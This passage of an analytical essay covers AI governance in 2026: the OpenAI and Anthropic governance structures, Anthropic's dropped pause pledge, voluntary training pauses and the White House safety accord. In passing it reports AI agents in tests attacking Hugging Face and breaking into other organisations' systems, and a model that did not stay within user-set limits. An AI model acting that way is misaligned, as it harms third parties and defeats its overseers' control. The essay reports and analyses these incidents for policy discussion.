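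These votes are an easy case under Olson's theory because the neighbours of a data centre each have a lot at stake, which gives them good reason to organise, unlike the households in the invented example about safety rules. A ballot measure also lets people vote on this question alone, which removes the obstacle that Stigler described. Neither condition holds for federal safety tests. A company that loses a local vote can also build elsewhere, and Google announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia after the election.

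### Who or what beat the industry

The November results don't clearly show that voters punished the AI industry. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose. But Republicans had closer ties to the industry, and they were losing for other reasons. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, Trump's approval stood at 38%, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran.

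In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Some of them may have turned against data centres because they already disliked Trump, who had praised the centres. But Reason reports that Democratic candidates who made data centres prominent in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. Those candidates may have been running in harder places, or Republicans may have taken the same position and left them nothing to attack.

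The Democratic wave probably explains most of the results in candidate races. The ballot measures are better evidence that the public dislikes the industry, because they passed in both Democratic and Republican areas.

Another reading is that one part of the AI industry beat another. Public First reported spending more than Leading the Future, and one of its large donors, Anthropic, sells AI models in competition with OpenAI. By Stigler's reasoning, a law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

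Values also seem to have been involved. The rules would bind Anthropic too, and employees of OpenAI and Google who gave to Public First were helping to fund a push for laws that their employers might not want. Carson's network also relied on a few rich donors, which is one way around Olson's free-rider problem. But the two networks differed less on policy than their slogans suggested. Both accepted some guardrails, and they disagreed most about preemption.

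For the third of the four checks, Public First must count as a rival interest, however sincere its donors are. If Congress passes a law that Anthropic wanted, with the help of members whom Public First supported, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the law passed because of the argument for it or because of a competitor's influence. A law that Anthropic opposed, or one that passed without its money, would be a clearer test. The protest by OpenAI's employees after the Bores race is a clearer example of an idea having influence, because the employees had no obvious financial reason to object to how their president used his money, and their protest cost Leading the Future a promised $25 million.

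## What AI companies did when their stated values became costly

OpenAI's employees had used their influence once before, in November 2023, when they helped defeat a board that was legally required to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control. The company also capped investors' returns, and the earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

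On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale in doubt. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

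It is unclear whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired reported in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him, but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

Whoever is right, the board could use its power only while the staff were willing to stay. If they had all moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, and Microsoft could have continued building similar models without a comparable board overseeing the work.

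### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a **public benefit corporation**, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than investors would supply under the old structure, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a change of structure.

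The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have a legal duty to protect the assets of charities. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the non-profit's control. That October, the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead. It removed the cap on returns and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's share.

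In return, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to this arrangement.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, however, so they largely supervise themselves. Employees could still revolt, as they did in 2023. But OpenAI now has to answer to two public officials who can take it to court, and no employee or investor can remove those officials by threatening to leave.

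### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up their company as a public benefit corporation. They also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so the public investors who bought shares in November 2026 cannot outvote them.

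The Trust protects Anthropic from investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. Its nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees would oppose the founders.

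### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge required no sacrifice at first, because Anthropic's models were not yet dangerous enough to trigger it.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 the models were much more capable and the company had far more revenue to lose.

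California's SB 53 could not have prevented the change, since Anthropic made it openly.

### The pauses of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, while executives pushed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, OpenAI put speed ahead of those concerns before the accident. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

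Both companies stopped some of their work. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the company's second in three months.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release | Two weeks |
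| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Six days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September training pause was broad but short. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) notes that four days after the pause began, OpenAI released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

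The company probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits users set. Holding back a finished product loses sales, whereas a six-day pause in training may cost little. But a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have shelved it too.

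### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase and linked to the letter. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

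He proposed that companies admit **embedded evaluators**, outside inspectors with much the same access as employees, who would check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Olson's theory helps explain why. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Olson thought small groups could overcome this kind of problem, so a handful of companies could in principle agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

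Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position allows for caution about one product but leaves each company to decide how much caution is enough.

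Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he did not think Amodei should decide the pace, because Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken without it. The company had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the aim was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how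 well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to making them safer, and more than 100 others were doing the same. Smaller research projects continued.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay's cost in money is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If launching the next model late cost a tenth of that, a made-up proportion, the company would lose about $780 million, less than 1% of the $81.3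 billion it had just raised by selling shares.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic decides when its precautions are good enough, and it released the products that earn money now as usual. The post also questions Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a frontier model to help build a more capable one. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

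Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection, because with an employee's access they could see the schedule and how staff classify their work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. The public would still depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

Amodei wrote in September that developers should let AI improve itself "very carefully, if at all". But on thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that such self-improvement is central to its business and that it will lose to its rivals without it. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic means to do it slowly under supervision, but the commercial pressure would give the company a strong motive to decide that its supervision is good enough.

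### The White House accord

The White House pact of September gave the industry a common set of promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

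The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord for their companies, and president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

No one can enforce the accord because Congress never passed it as a law and the signatories agreed on no penalties. Each company picks its own auditor and the accord sets no common test, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The signatories also did not agree to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

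The accord may still have some indirect force, because a company that falsely described its audits to customers or shareholders could be sued for deceiving them. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

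The accord fits Yew and Judge's prediction about voluntary standards well, but Amodei's November essay fits it badly, because he wrote that only a law could make every company comply and called for a law that would let a regulator block a dangerous model.

### Two promises on the four checks

The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring do fairly well on the checks. OpenAI and its investors failed to end the non-profit's control, although they won unlimited returns, much as Britain's slave owners won compensation when slavery was abolished. The conditions bind the company, and two attorneys general can enforce them, but no public conflict has tested whether the attorneys general would.

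Competitors' interests complicate this case. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, sued to stop the conversion, and Meta urged California's attorney general to block it. These rivals added to the pressure, but they probably don't explain the result, because the officials had their own legal reasons to act. The conditions have been in place for just over a year.

Anthropic's pledge to pause fails most of the checks. No organised interest opposed it in 2023, since the company wrote it for itself. Nobody outside the company could enforce it, and it lasted less than two and a half years. It passes only the check on rival interests, because no competitor backed it. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than OpenAI's investors do, yet OpenAI's commitment has survived so far and Anthropic's did not, most likely because OpenAI could not change its commitment without the agreement of public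 officials.

### Why companies held back at all

Anthropic and OpenAI restrained themselves in 2026, although no law required it. The reason may have been conviction, pressure from their staff, fear of lawsuits and regulation, or a wish to look responsible to investors.

The best evidence that a company acted from conviction would be a large sacrifice that nobody had demanded and that brought no publicity. Amodei claims that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a lead of several months. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so fear of a similar scandal is a less likely motive. But the claim is his own, and he made it in October, shortly before the share sale. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't,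 and at other times has no choice.

Staff can make restraint profitable, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, employees' values change what is in a company's interest, as Rodrik's theory allows. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September before all his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to bring back a chief executive, when their own share sale was at stake.

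Researchers could test this explanation by comparing companies. If staff pressure matters, companies where more employees signed the July letter should have slowed more, even after accounting for how many accidents each had.

The timing of OpenAI's pauses is consistent with fear of legal trouble, since both came soon after its agents had intruded on other people's systems. Duball reports a class action against the company over the Hugging Face attack, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But engineers who only wanted to stop the harm would have paused at the same times. Internal messages could show what managers were discussing then, and the lawsuit may make some of them public. Such documents settled a similar question about Meta in Taiwan.

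If Anthropic had delayed out of concern for its reputation, we would expect it to have publicised the delay before the share sale. It did disclose the delay beforehand, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, but Tech Trenches found it listed among the risks to investors, as something that might reduce revenue. The essay that presented the delay as leadership came after Anthropic had received the money. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing explanation, although the share price still mattered to the founders and staff. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, but this is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

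The next evidence may come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by then. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because the security work may be finished. If Anthropic keeps waiting after a competitor releases a stronger model, while its own share price falls and no accident or lawsuit accounts for the decision, conviction will be by far the best explanation.
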